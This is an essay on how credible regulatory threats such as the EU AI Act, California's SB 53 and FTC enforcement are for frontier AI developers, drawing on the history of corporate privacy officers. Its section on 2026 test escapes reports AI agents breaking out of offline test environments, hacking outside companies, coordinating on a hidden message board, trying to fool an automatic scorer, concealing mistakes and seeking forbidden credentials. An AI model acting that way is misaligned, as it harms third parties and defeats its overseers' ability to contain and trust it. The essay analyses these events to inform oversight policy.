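# How credible is the threat of regulation facing frontier AI developers since 2023?

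## What makes a regulatory threat credible, and how it could strengthen a safety team

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Each has some form of safety team, which tests models for dangerous abilities or behaviour and advises on whether and how to release them. Managers can overrule that advice. Since 2023, governments in Europe and the United States have written rules for these companies, opened investigations into them and set up institutes to test their models. This could change whose advice prevails inside the companies.

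Suppose that, shortly before a launch, a safety team finds that a new model is much better at breaking into computer systems than anyone expected, and asks for a month's delay to build safeguards. The product team has a launch date to meet and a rival about to release something similar. If the safety team can say only that the model is worrying, the decision depends on how far the chief executive trusts its judgement, and that worry is hard to weigh against a month of lost sales. The team has a stronger case if it can say that a regulator will ask for the test results, treat the missing safeguard as a breach, and impose a penalty that the finance department can estimate. This argument works only when the threat is credible, meaning that managers believe in the legal consequences enough to change what they do. It has worked in American privacy law, where fear of a regulator helped turn the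 chief privacy officer from a minor post into a powerful one.

### What safety teams had before the law arrived

The main document a safety team can cite is its company's safety framework, which sets out how the company tests for severe risks and what it does when a model reaches a danger threshold. OpenAI calls its version the Preparedness Framework. It also has two related bodies, a Safety Advisory Group and a Safety and Security Committee, and OpenAI (2026) promised to take the lessons of its worst security incident to both. These arrangements give a safety team a place in the process, but the company writes the framework and can revise it.

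Before 2025, most of frontier AI developers' duties were voluntary. Seven companies promised the White House in July 2023 that they would test their models before release, and sixteen pledged at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks. A company that broke such a promise risked embarrassment and perhaps a claim that it had misled the public. The EU's AI Act has imposed binding duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, though the European Commission's AI Office could not supervise compliance until 2 August 2026, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. California's governor signed SB 53, the state's law on frontier models, in 2025. As of September 2026, the United States still had no comprehensive federal law on AI, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

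### From an outside threat to inside influence

A law can strengthen a safety team most directly by requiring a specific post or process. If a statute requires a company to assess severe risks before release, the product team cannot legally skip the assessment, and whoever signs it gains something close to a veto. But a company can give the job to someone who signs everything. Scholars of regulation call this symbolic compliance, meaning policies, posts and paperwork that look like obedience to a law but change little in practice.

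The AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", but nobody can look up how much mitigation is enough. Under this kind of regulatory ambiguity, where the meaning of a broad standard emerges case by case, managers need someone who can predict what the regulator will accept. To predict whether a safeguard against hacking will be good enough, for example, that person probably has to understand the model. Managers don't need such an expert to follow a precise rule, such as a 15-day deadline for filing a report. Ambiguity helps the expert only while a regulator is actually deciding cases, because otherwise managers can read the standard however suits them and nobody corrects them.

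Fear of penalties can also win a safety team money and a say over release dates. A threat that managers believe in can redirect a frontier developer within weeks. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company began a drive to harden its defences in April 2026, moving roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Its product teams stopped developing most new features, and in the summer it paused some of its riskier model training for several weeks. Anthropic attributed these changes to fears about attackers and its own models' conduct, so they are not evidence that a legal threat has had the same effect.

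Legal protection for staff who speak up could also strengthen a safety team. Fried and Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that an OpenAI employee who wants the company to disclose an incident and loses the argument can take the matter to senior leadership. An employee whom the law protects from dismissal can instead go outside the company to a regulator, and managers who know this have more reason to take the warning seriously while it is still an internal matter.

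The same outside threat can also give influence to the company's lawyers rather than its safety team. A manager who fears a lawsuit calls the general counsel, not the head of safety research. Lawyers try to limit liability, and they can do so in ways that hinder safety work. They may want staff to put fewer concerns in writing, run narrower tests (a bad result on file proves that the company knew), and investigate under legal privilege, so that few colleagues can read the findings. A safety researcher would want the bad result circulated. A larger fine could therefore leave the safety team weaker than before, because the company would take more care over its records than over the safety of its releases.

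Whether regulation gives more influence to the safety team or to the lawyers probably depends on the kind of duty it imposes. If compliance depends on whether a risk was acceptable, the company needs people who can judge the risk. If it depends on whether a published statement was accurate, the easiest response is to publish less, which a lawyer can arrange alone. Real procedures combine judging risk with limiting what is published. Under the disclosure process that Fried and Sabin described, OpenAI's safety and alignment teams review suspected incidents and sort them by how much investigation they need, but the company can withhold details because of legal and security obligations.

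### Putting a price on the threat

Economists have a standard way of measuring such a threat. Gary Becker set it out in *Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach* (1968), where he treated offenders as people who compare what they gain from breaking the law with what they expect it to cost them. For a company, the expected cost is roughly:

expected cost = (chance that the regulator catches and punishes the company × size of the sanction) + cost of delay + cost of lost reputation

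Delay and lost reputation stand outside the bracket because an investigation can bring both even when it ends without a penalty.

Suppose a company has yearly revenue of $20 billion and its managers put the chance of punishment at 5%. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches of the duties on general-purpose models. The maximum fine for this company would be $600 million, with an expected cost of $30 million. SB 53 sets a fixed maximum of $1 million for a single violation, which would have an expected cost of $50,000.

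These sums mean more next to the price of the delay that the safety team wants. Say the new model would bring in a tenth of the company's revenue, $2 billion a year or about $5.5 million a day, and say that sales missed during a delay never come back. An expected fine of $30 million then justifies waiting five and a half days. The month that the safety team asked for costs about $164 million, and for the fine alone to justify it, managers would have to put the chance of punishment at about 27%. With the fixed fine no probability is high enough, since even certain punishment costs less than five hours of sales. (Using revenue instead of profit overstates what delay costs, but not by enough to rescue the $1 million fine.)

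The safety team can claim credit only for the amount by which its advice reduces the expected cost, which is smaller still. If a month's delay would cut the chance of punishment from 5% to 2%, the advice saves an expected $18 million.

Becker's formula leaves out a good deal. A rich company can decide to pay a fine, but it cannot pay its way out of an order to withdraw a product. If a regulator took the invented company's new model off the market for six months, the company would lose $1 billion in sales. At the same 5% chance, the expected cost would be $50 million, well above that of the maximum European fine. Customers who moved to a rival in the meantime might stay there. A consent order, in which a company settles a case by accepting binding duties, often for many years, is also hard to express as a single sum. It may matter more to a safety team than any fine if the duties include outside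 audits or a named officer.

The formula also treats the company as one person doing one calculation, but the manager who decides on the launch may earn a bonus for it this year and work elsewhere by the time a case ends. Nobody knows the 5% either. Managers guess it from what they have seen regulators do, so one well-publicised penalty can change the guess a lot, and so can several years without one. Becker reported a common view among people with experience of the courts that a change in the chance of conviction affects behaviour more than a change in the punishment. If that holds for companies, a large maximum fine that nobody has ever paid is a weak threat.

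### Five tests of credibility

A company is punished only if the law covers what it did, the regulator finds out, and the regulator acts on what it knows. Suppose the chances of these are 50%, 40% and 25%, each assuming the previous conditions are met. Multiplied together, they give a 5% chance of punishment, so the expected cost of the $600 million fine is $30 million. If the regulator were certain to find out, the chance of punishment would rise to 12.5% and the expected cost to $75 million. But if the law does not cover the conduct, the expected cost is zero, however large the fine.

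Adding the sanction itself, and time, gives five tests for any regulator:

1. Does the law cover the conduct? A duty to report physical injuries, for instance, does nothing about a model that breaks into a database.
2. Would the regulator find out? It may have inspectors, access to models or protected informants, or it may depend on what the company chooses to publish.
3. Does it have the staff and the will to act? A case against a frontier developer takes engineers as well as lawyers, and it takes officials ready to face the political cost.
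4. Does the sanction matter to the company? The comparison is with the value of releasing on time, and it includes orders and binding duties as well as money.
5. Will the power last? A company that expects a legislature to repeal a law, or expects preemption (the overriding of state law by federal law in the United States), has reason to wait instead of building a stronger safety team.

A regulator can matter without scoring well on all five, but a complete failure on coverage, detection or willingness to act is hard to offset with strengths elsewhere. Durability is the easiest to overlook. A safety team gains standing over years, as managers see its predictions about the regulator come true, and a regulatory power that lapses after eighteen months gives the team little time to build that standing.

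### The 2026 test escapes

A series of accidents in the summer of 2026 tested several regulators at once. From July, developers disclosed that models had broken into outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Developers run these tests without the safeguards used in their public products so they can see a model's full capabilities.

OpenAI had the largest case. In early July it set tens of thousands of agents, copies of a model that work on their own with software tools, to solve hacking exercises in an environment it meant to keep offline. Many of the exercises were impossible to solve in the permitted way. Agents looked for ways to cheat, got onto the internet, and between 11 and 13 July broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior,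 reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents that communicated on an improvised message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public product.

OpenAI had early warnings, according to the technical report it published on 26 August. The first messages between agents dated from May, and around 26 May an internal team saw both the message board and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders linked it to the hacking exercises, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. A week later the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI then found that agents had taken control of the service, so it shut the service down and paused tests until 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident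 response had not understood what the message board meant. OpenAI conceded that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner. The 27 June decision is about the closest example in the public record of how developers weigh caution against speed in everyday work. On-call staff judged whether to halt a test, and nobody outside the company knew there was a decision to make.

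Hugging Face made the first public disclosure on 16 July. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company announced an intrusion by an autonomous AI system, said it did not know which model was responsible, and said it had contacted law enforcement. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reported that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, an internal alert pointed OpenAI to its own models. It told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July. OpenAI took a week to notice its models' involvement, then disclosed it within about a day.

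OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. After scanning roughly 141,000 test transcripts, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had broken into outside systems in three incidents. In its later alignment assessment, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January 2026, that the first scan had missed; Infosecurity Magazine dated that disclosure to 9 September. All four happened in exercises built by an outside testing partner. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it to them. In the most serious case, a model uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 systems installed it. In another, a model downloaded a company's user data in bulk and deleted records. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported unauthorised actions by a Claude model in one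 of its own tests, for which the institute had deliberately provided internet access.

Meta and Google followed, both amid press reports. Mann's exclusive for The Information, *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, cited unnamed sources in describing a Meta model that had breached a company and changed its internal systems. On 5 August, Meta confirmed that one of its models had hacked another company and blamed an error by its testing partner, Irregular, according to Reuters' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration* (2026).

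Google took longer to confirm its incident publicly. Its Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies in May, also during a test run by Irregular. Google confirmed this on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal had the story. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) quoted Irregular as saying that it had notified all the relevant developers in late July. If so, about seven weeks passed between notice and public confirmation. Google said that it had contacted the three companies and that the model stopped once it determined that its targets were real.

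In September, Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki forum. OpenAI had not disclosed the incident (MacDonald, 2026, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). On 16 September, the company published six further cases of misbehaviour, the earliest from the previous October, including models that concealed mistakes or sought credentials they had no permission to use. It also gave itself six business days to publish a case that is ready for disclosure and twelve for one that needs a minor investigation. Complex cases that involve third parties have a longer, open-ended track. Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the company was doing this voluntarily because the industry had no framework with explicit disclosure standards.

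The public learned of these break-ins from a victim, the developers and journalists. Only one government body uncovered an incident, while examining its own test, and it has no power to punish. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead member on AI, complained to The Next Web that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". In California, state officials said the Hugging Face breach fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, while the attorney general announced an investigation. In Washington, a Senate letter about the Meta case, published by the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026), called for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure obligations, none of which existed for such tests.

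The developers also decided what to call these events. According to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), Google said it did not regard its incidents as misalignment, the term for a model pursuing aims or using means that its makers did not intend. Anthropic first described its incidents as closer to operational failures. Six weeks later, after testing how the models behaved when researchers altered the evidence they saw, it concluded that the models had been misaligned because they had explained away signs that the targets were real and had recklessly continued. The reclassification came from Anthropic's own researchers, and it made the company look worse. Where a legal duty depends on the kind of event that took place, such research can determine whether the duty applies.

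Outside investigators saw part of the OpenAI case, on terms OpenAI had agreed to. They were Wijk and Cotra of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises, took no payment, and read or scanned some 1,300 transcripts with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. They acknowledged that using this model was a weakness, since it was one of the two under investigation. Their access was enough to correct OpenAI's account. OpenAI had said in July that its models were trying to get the test's answers. The investigators found that the models could already produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

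The investigation's limits mattered more for any question of responsibility. It covered 26 June to 13 July and concentrated on the final week, so the warnings of May fell outside it. It also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, although Wijk and colleagues stated that, except where they noted it, no redaction removed anything important to their conclusions. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that "what OpenAI knew and when the company knew it" remained an open question. A regulator building a case would start with that question. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported that METR itself acknowledged that a full inquiry into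 the causes of such an incident could take weeks or months.

Anthropic offered METR wider terms for its own four incidents: an initial eight weeks that the two sides can extend, access to transcripts from outside the incident period, and staff with permission to share confidential information. It is less certain how much of what METR learns will reach the public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a separate study that November of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, carried a notice that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions freely. Anthropic said it made the redactions because the material could help other developers move faster.

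## The US Federal Trade Commission and the rise of chief privacy officers

Unlike METR, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal agency for consumer protection and competition, can investigate a company without its permission. The FTC can order a company to hand over documents and make executives testify. In October 2026 it demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic.

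The FTC has no AI statute to enforce against frontier AI developers. Its main tool is a ban on "unfair or deceptive" business practices, which Congress enacted in 1938. The FTC used the same ban to become the leading American privacy regulator from the late 1990s. In 2019, it still had only about 40 staff working on privacy and data security, compared with roughly 500 at the British data protection regulator.

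The chief privacy officer appeared in the same years. The internet advertising firm AllAdvantage appointed one of the first in 1999. By 2002 there were enough privacy officers to support two professional bodies, which merged that year, according to Wikipedia's article *Chief privacy officer*. Many early officers had little more than the title.

### A broad standard, filled in by settlements

The FTC considers a business practice deceptive if it would probably mislead a customer acting reasonably about something that matters to the customer's choices, whatever the company intended. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably have avoided and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

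Neither definition mentions privacy, but when websites began to publish privacy policies in the late 1990s, mostly voluntarily, the FTC treated those policies as promises. In 1998 it accused GeoCities, a host of personal web pages, of misleading users about what it did with their information. In 2005 it went further with BJ's Wholesale Club, a retail chain that had left customers' card details poorly protected. The FTC argued that such weak security was unfair in itself, without accusing BJ's of breaking a promise.

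Both companies settled, as nearly all do. FTC staff investigate and draft a complaint, and the company negotiates a consent order, usually without admitting that it broke the law. The commissioners vote on the order, invite public comment for 30 days and then make it final. A typical privacy order lasts 20 years. It requires the company to run a privacy or security programme, name an employee responsible for it, and pay an outside assessor to examine it every two years. If the company breaks the order, the government can ask a court for civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation, at the 2025 rate.

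FTC settlements leave almost no court rulings to show companies what the agency will accept. In *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy*, Solove and Hartzog (2014) argued that companies learned this from the settlements instead. Privacy lawyers read each new complaint the way other lawyers read judgments, looking for the practice that had got the company into trouble, and advised clients to avoid it. A ban of a few words thus grew into a detailed body of expectations, which Solove and Hartzog considered the broadest and most influential force in American privacy regulation. In a companion article, *The Scope and Potential of FTC Data Protection*, Hartzog and Solove defended the agency's authority to regulate in this way and saw room for it to go further.

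The comparison with common law is imperfect because a settlement records what one company agreed to, and no judge has tested the theory behind it. The Mercatus Center's *Informational Injury in FTC Privacy and Data Security Cases* praised the agency's flexibility but argued that it should move closer to a real common law, in which courts work out harm case by case. Companies that fought the FTC in court had mixed results. In a 2015 case against the hotel group Wyndham, an appeals court confirmed that the FTC could treat poor data security as unfair. Three years later, another appeals court threw out an order against LabMD, a medical testing laboratory, because it required a reasonable security programme without specifying what that meant. A broad standard can therefore be hard to enforce through an order, even if it worries companies.

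### What the privacy officers said

The best evidence that this changed anything inside companies comes from *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011), by the Berkeley professors Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan. Scholars had long described American privacy law as weak, incomplete and confusing. Bamberger and Mulligan largely accepted that description of the statutes, but pointed out that nobody had made a sustained study since 1994 of how companies managed privacy. They interviewed a small group of chief privacy officers whom others in the profession had identified as leaders.

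These officers described compliance with the specific statutes on health or financial data as only the minimum their job required, and the rest as protecting customers' trust and expectations. They said two legal developments had pushed their companies this way. One was the FTC's conduct. The agency applied a broad standard, could take enforcement action against almost any business, and kept changing its view of which practices were acceptable.

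Suppose a product manager wants to sell advertising using location data that customers provided to get directions. A detailed rule might require a notice and a box to tick, which a lawyer can add the week before launch without anyone having to ask whether the idea is good. Under the FTC's standard, somebody has to predict whether customers would feel misled, whether the FTC would agree, and whether last month's settlement with another company has changed the answer. That person needs to understand the product early enough to change it. This uncertainty gave the privacy officer a reason to attend design meetings and an argument for a larger budget.

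The other development was a set of state laws on data breaches. California's, in force from July 2003, required companies to tell people when their unencrypted personal data had been obtained without authorisation, and most states copied it. The case of ChoicePoint, a data broker, shows how such a law could combine with the FTC's powers. In early 2005 the company warned about 35,000 Californians that it had sold their records to identity thieves posing as legitimate businesses. After an outcry, it warned people in the rest of the country too. Within weeks it had hired a former federal security official, Carol DiBattiste, as its chief credentialing, compliance and privacy officer, reporting to a committee of the board. In January 2006 it agreed to pay $15 million to settle the FTC's case, mostly as a penalty under a separate law on credit reports. The state law had made the failure public,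 and ChoicePoint created the senior post before the FTC imposed anything. Bamberger and Mulligan's interviewees said that news of a rival's breach could help them too, by giving them something concrete to show their own executives.

Mulligan and Bamberger then extended the work to Europe. They told Solove in an interview that they had questioned chief privacy officers in the United States, Germany, France, Spain and the UK, along with engineers at the same firms, regulators and other practitioners. They conducted almost a hundred interviews in total, according to *The Modern Privacy Function*. Privacy officers had the most power in Germany and the United States, which surprised the researchers because the two legal systems have so little in common. Their book *Privacy on the Ground* (2015) linked this result to ambiguity in regulation. Germany and the United States had more open-ended regulation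 and the strongest privacy management. France and Spain had more detailed rules, and companies there leaned towards compliance procedures kept separate from the business.

These studies cannot show that the FTC caused privacy officers to gain power. The American interviewees were people their peers regarded as leaders, so the sample left out officers who worked under the same FTC but had no budget and were not consulted. Leaders also have some reason to describe their jobs as strategic. Other possible causes emerged in the same years. A federal health privacy rule required hospitals and insurers to name a privacy official, and *Chief privacy officer* attributes the post's spread partly to European data laws of the late 1990s.

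The comparison between countries has a similar problem. Germany had ambiguous standards, but it also protected data protection officers from dismissal and gave works councils a say over employee monitoring. Either of these could explain why German officers were strong. Five countries are too few to separate these causes, so I would put more weight on the mechanism than on the ranking, because the mechanism makes sense and many interviewees described it independently.

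### The case that it was mostly paperwork

Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, came to a much less hopeful view of ambiguity by studying American employers after the civil rights laws of the 1960s. Those laws banned discrimination without specifying what employers had to do. Employers responded by creating equal-opportunity offices, written policies and grievance procedures. These became standard across industries, partly because personnel professionals promoted them, and judges then began to accept their existence as evidence that an employer had not discriminated. In *Working Law* (2016), Edelman called the outcome symbolic because companies had helped define compliance in a way that favoured structures over results.

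Edelman, Bamberger and Mulligan all start from a vague law and a new class of professionals, but Edelman disagrees with the other two about what happens next. Ari Waldman, a law professor, applied Edelman's theory to privacy. For *Designing Without Privacy* (2018), Waldman interviewed engineers and other technology workers as well as lawyers and privacy staff, and found that the strong commitments chief privacy officers described had often not reached the people who wrote the code. Engineers tended to think of privacy as a notice to users or as encryption, and they made many decisions about personal data without much guidance. Waldman's later book *Industry Unbound* (2021) described privacy assessments that had shrunk to checklists, and argued that the privacy staff's own routines helped companies go on collecting data.

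Some of the disagreement arises because the two sides asked different people. A privacy officer who briefs the board can be sincere about the company's values while an engineer at the same company has never met anyone from the privacy office. Bamberger and Mulligan also interviewed engineers, but at firms with well-regarded privacy leaders, where those values were more likely to reach engineers.

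A better reply to the critics than pointing to the sample is that even a post created for show is filled by a person, who may take the job seriously, hire others and build alliances with the regulator or the press. Edelman's own work allowed for this. Whether it happens probably depends on what the regulator accepts as proof. The judges Edelman studied came to accept the existence of a policy as proof. In the BJ's case, the FTC examined how the retailer had actually stored card data, so a good policy would not have helped. But most of the agency's orders then relied on assessors whom the company chose and paid, and an assessor who mainly checks that procedures exist is close to what Edelman warned about.

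### Facebook's 2019 settlement

Facebook had been under a consent order since 2012, after the FTC accused it of deceiving users about who could see their information. The order required a privacy programme and outside assessments, but these did not prevent Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, from obtaining data on tens of millions of users through another developer's app. The affair became a scandal in March 2018. In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its 2018 revenue, for violating the 2012 order and other breaches. It was the largest privacy penalty any regulator had imposed.

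The new order went much further into the company's organisation than the old one:

- An independent privacy committee of the board oversees privacy decisions. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, controlled most of the shareholder votes but could not remove its members alone, because removal takes a two-thirds majority.
- Compliance officers run the privacy programme. The committee approves their appointment, and only the committee can dismiss them.
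- Zuckerberg and the compliance officers must each certify to the FTC every quarter that the programme complies with the order. Someone who knowingly signs a false certificate risks personal civil or criminal penalties.
- Staff must review the privacy risks of every new or changed product before launch and document the decision.
- The company must report an incident that compromises the data of 500 or more users within 30 days of discovering it.

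These terms strengthened the position of a compliance officer inside Facebook more than the $5 billion penalty did. The officer could no longer be fired for annoying the chief executive, and the chief executive had a personal reason to listen before signing. No frontier developer's safety team has comparable protection under a consent order. OpenAI's board created the company's Safety and Security Committee, which somewhat resembles Facebook's privacy committee, and no federal order prevents the company from changing it.

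Two of the five FTC commissioners voted against the settlement. One of them, Rohit Chopra, objected that it gave executives broad immunity for past conduct and let Facebook decide how much data to collect, so long as it documented its reasons. Investors didn't seem alarmed, as Facebook's shares rose by nearly 2% on the day news of the expected fine leaked. In *The FTC Can Rise to the Privacy Challenge, but Not Without Help From Congress*, Hoofnagle, Hartzog and Solove (2019) described critics who considered the fine and the oversight reforms insignificant compared with Facebook's profits.

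Later evidence supports both sides. By its own account, Meta (formerly Facebook) had spent more than $8 billion on privacy by early 2025, and its privacy teams had grown from a few hundred people to more than 3,000. In May 2023, however, the FTC alleged that the company had violated the 2020 version of the order (a court approved the settlement in April 2020) and said an independent assessor had found gaps and weaknesses in the privacy programme. In May 2025 NPR reported, citing internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision. That October Meta cut jobs in the group that carried out reviews, so the review required by the order continued with fewer people in a position to object.

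Other companies were making similar choices. *The Chief Privacy Officer's New Priorities*, a 2025 article by the executive search firm Spencer Stuart, reported that some organisations were scaling back their traditional privacy functions and moving the resources elsewhere.

### Twitter's order in November 2022

An FTC order's value to people inside a company is clearest when the owner doesn't want to follow it. Twitter came under an FTC order in 2011 after hackers got into its systems. In May 2022 it paid $150 million for breaking that order by targeting advertising with phone numbers and email addresses it had asked users for to secure their accounts. A new 20-year order required Twitter to review the privacy and security risks of new products before launching them.

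Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, dismissed about half the staff and rushed out a paid version of its verification badge. By 10 November the chief privacy officer, the chief information security officer and the chief compliance officer had all resigned. In an internal message published by The Verge, a company lawyer warned colleagues that engineers would have to self-certify that their work met the FTC's requirements, and that this exposed the engineers to personal and legal risk. An FTC spokesperson said the agency was following events with "deep concern".

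The order did not give the three officers enough power to slow the launch, and it did not keep them in their jobs. Unlike Facebook's order, it did not give a board committee control over their dismissal. On this evidence it looks close to worthless, but a February 2024 letter to Congress from Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, described an incident in which it seems to have mattered. In December 2022, Musk had told staff to give an outside journalist unlimited access to the company's systems. Longtime security employees intervened because they worried that this would expose private user data and violate the order, and the outsiders had to rely on employees to look things up for them. Khan's account drew on sworn testimony from former employees, though the FTC was also defending an investigation that congressional Republicans had attacked as harassment.

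An order can therefore give a security engineer much stronger grounds than an internal policy would for refusing an owner's instruction. In this case it worked against a narrow request with an obvious legal problem, and only because people who knew the order were still at the company. Khan announced no penalty in her letter. By then X, formerly Twitter, had asked a court to end or change the order and to block Musk's deposition, and had lost.

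Concealing information from the FTC can also expose individuals to criminal prosecution. In 2016 hackers stole data on 57 million Uber users and drivers while the FTC was investigating an earlier breach. Joe Sullivan, Uber's chief security officer, arranged to pay the hackers and keep the theft quiet. A jury convicted him in 2022 of obstructing the FTC's investigation, and he received three years' probation. Heads of safety at AI developers, or their lawyers, are likely to consider this case when answering an FTC demand.

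### No fine for a first offence

The $5 billion and $150 million penalties were both for companies that had already settled with the FTC. The agency generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of the ban on unfair or deceptive practices. It used to ask federal courts to make such companies repay what they had gained, but in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the law the agency relied on allowed injunctions, not repayment. The FTC can still seek compensation for dishonest or fraudulent conduct through a slower process, and it can seek penalties for first violations of some specific laws, such as the one on children's online privacy.

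If the hypothetical company from the earlier calculations, with revenue of $20 billion, were already under an order and paid the same share of revenue as Facebook, the penalty would be $1.8 billion. At a 5% chance, the expected cost is $90 million, which is three times the expected cost of the maximum European fine and enough to justify delaying the model by about 16 days. Without an earlier order, the expected fine is zero. The company would still face the cost of an investigation and the prospect of 20 years under supervision, which might worry managers who think long term. Eight years passed between the FTC's first complaint against Facebook and the order that protected its compliance officers, which is longer than the time from OpenAI's release of GPT-2 to December 2026.

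The one FTC sanction that could hurt an AI company at its first offence is an order to delete its models. In 2021 the FTC made Everalbum, a photo storage app, delete the face-recognition models it had built with users' photos after allegedly misleading those users. Losing a frontier model would cost a developer far more than most fines. But the FTC's reasoning was that Everalbum should not keep what it had built with improperly obtained data, which doesn't clearly apply to a developer that trained a model lawfully and then failed to contain it during a test.

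### The FTC and frontier developers

The FTC's first known inquiry into a frontier developer, OpenAI, began in 2023. That July, the Washington Post published the agency's 20-page demand for information about false statements ChatGPT had made about real people, a leak of users' data, and how the company assessed risks before releasing a model. Two years later, the FTC had announced neither a complaint nor a settlement. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including Alphabet, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, to explain how they tested companion chatbots and monitored their effects on children. The FTC issued those orders under its power to conduct studies, which need not lead to a case.

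In December 2025 the FTC cancelled an AI order after about a year, though companies were used to FTC orders lasting 20 years. The order had settled a case against Rytr, whose writing tool could generate fake customer reviews. The FTC concluded that the order placed an undue burden on AI innovation. In its AI Action Plan, the Trump administration had told the agency to look for such orders. The White House has also tried to use the FTC against state AI laws.

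The current investigation is much broader. Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) called it the first official US regulatory action on rogue AI agents. It is unclear when the investigation began. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* cites an FTC spokesperson who said the agency opened it in the summer. *FTC probe into OpenAI and Anthropic could force executives to testify* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a senior official told the New York Post at the end of September that it was "a few weeks" old, but also that it predated the Hugging Face attack in July. The Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) relayed the Post's report that it had been under way for months. The date matters a little, because if the investigation began before July,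 the FTC had some idea of the problem without relying on a company's blog post.

On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which work like subpoenas and ran to more than 50 pages each. The agency sought documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). Twelve days later it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Individuals at other AI companies had also received such demands, according to an FTC spokesperson cited in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). OpenAI promised to "engage constructively", according to *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026).

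If a developer advertised its models as safe when they weren't, or published a safety framework and ignored it, the FTC could treat this as deception, as it once treated broken privacy policies. The agency's lawyers might find such a case easier to bring. In a 2016 review of Chris Hoofnagle's history of the FTC, Rebecca Tushnet highlighted its account of a tension between consumer protection lawyers, who regard a misrepresentation as wrong in itself, and the agency's economists, who want evidence of a separate harm before the government acts.

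An unfairness case would resemble the one against BJ's, but the FTC would allege poor containment of a model instead of poor protection of card data. It would be harder to win because the FTC would have to show substantial injury to consumers, and Hugging Face, the main victim of OpenAI's agents, is a company. Anthropic's incidents may fit better, since one model downloaded a company's user data and another viewed an individual's personal data after taking control of an outside system (Almazora, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands*). No court has decided whether the unfairness standard covers a laboratory accident of this kind. According to Reuters, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson has suggested that developers should be liable for harm when they instruct agents in cybersecurity tests that end in real hacks.

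The FTC can get much of the information it needs by compelling organisations to provide it. For example, it can demand to know what OpenAI's managers knew in May and June, the period that METR's investigators did not cover. But the agency also plans to demand information from METR. If an evaluator expects the government to obtain its notes, companies may give it less access, and it may write less down. I don't know of evidence that this has happened yet.

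The agency's willingness to act is harder to judge. In a New York Post interview relayed by Yang for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, a senior official insisted that existing law was sufficient, but also said that the investigation should not hinder American dominance in AI and that the FTC was not asking the companies to stop or change anything. The FTC's technology office was recruiting for the investigation after the agency had dismissed some of the technologists who joined under Khan. Ferguson has argued that leading developers ask for regulation to keep competitors out. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported that he also doubts the sincerity of companies that want both safety rules and antitrust exemptions that would let them agree to limit AI development.

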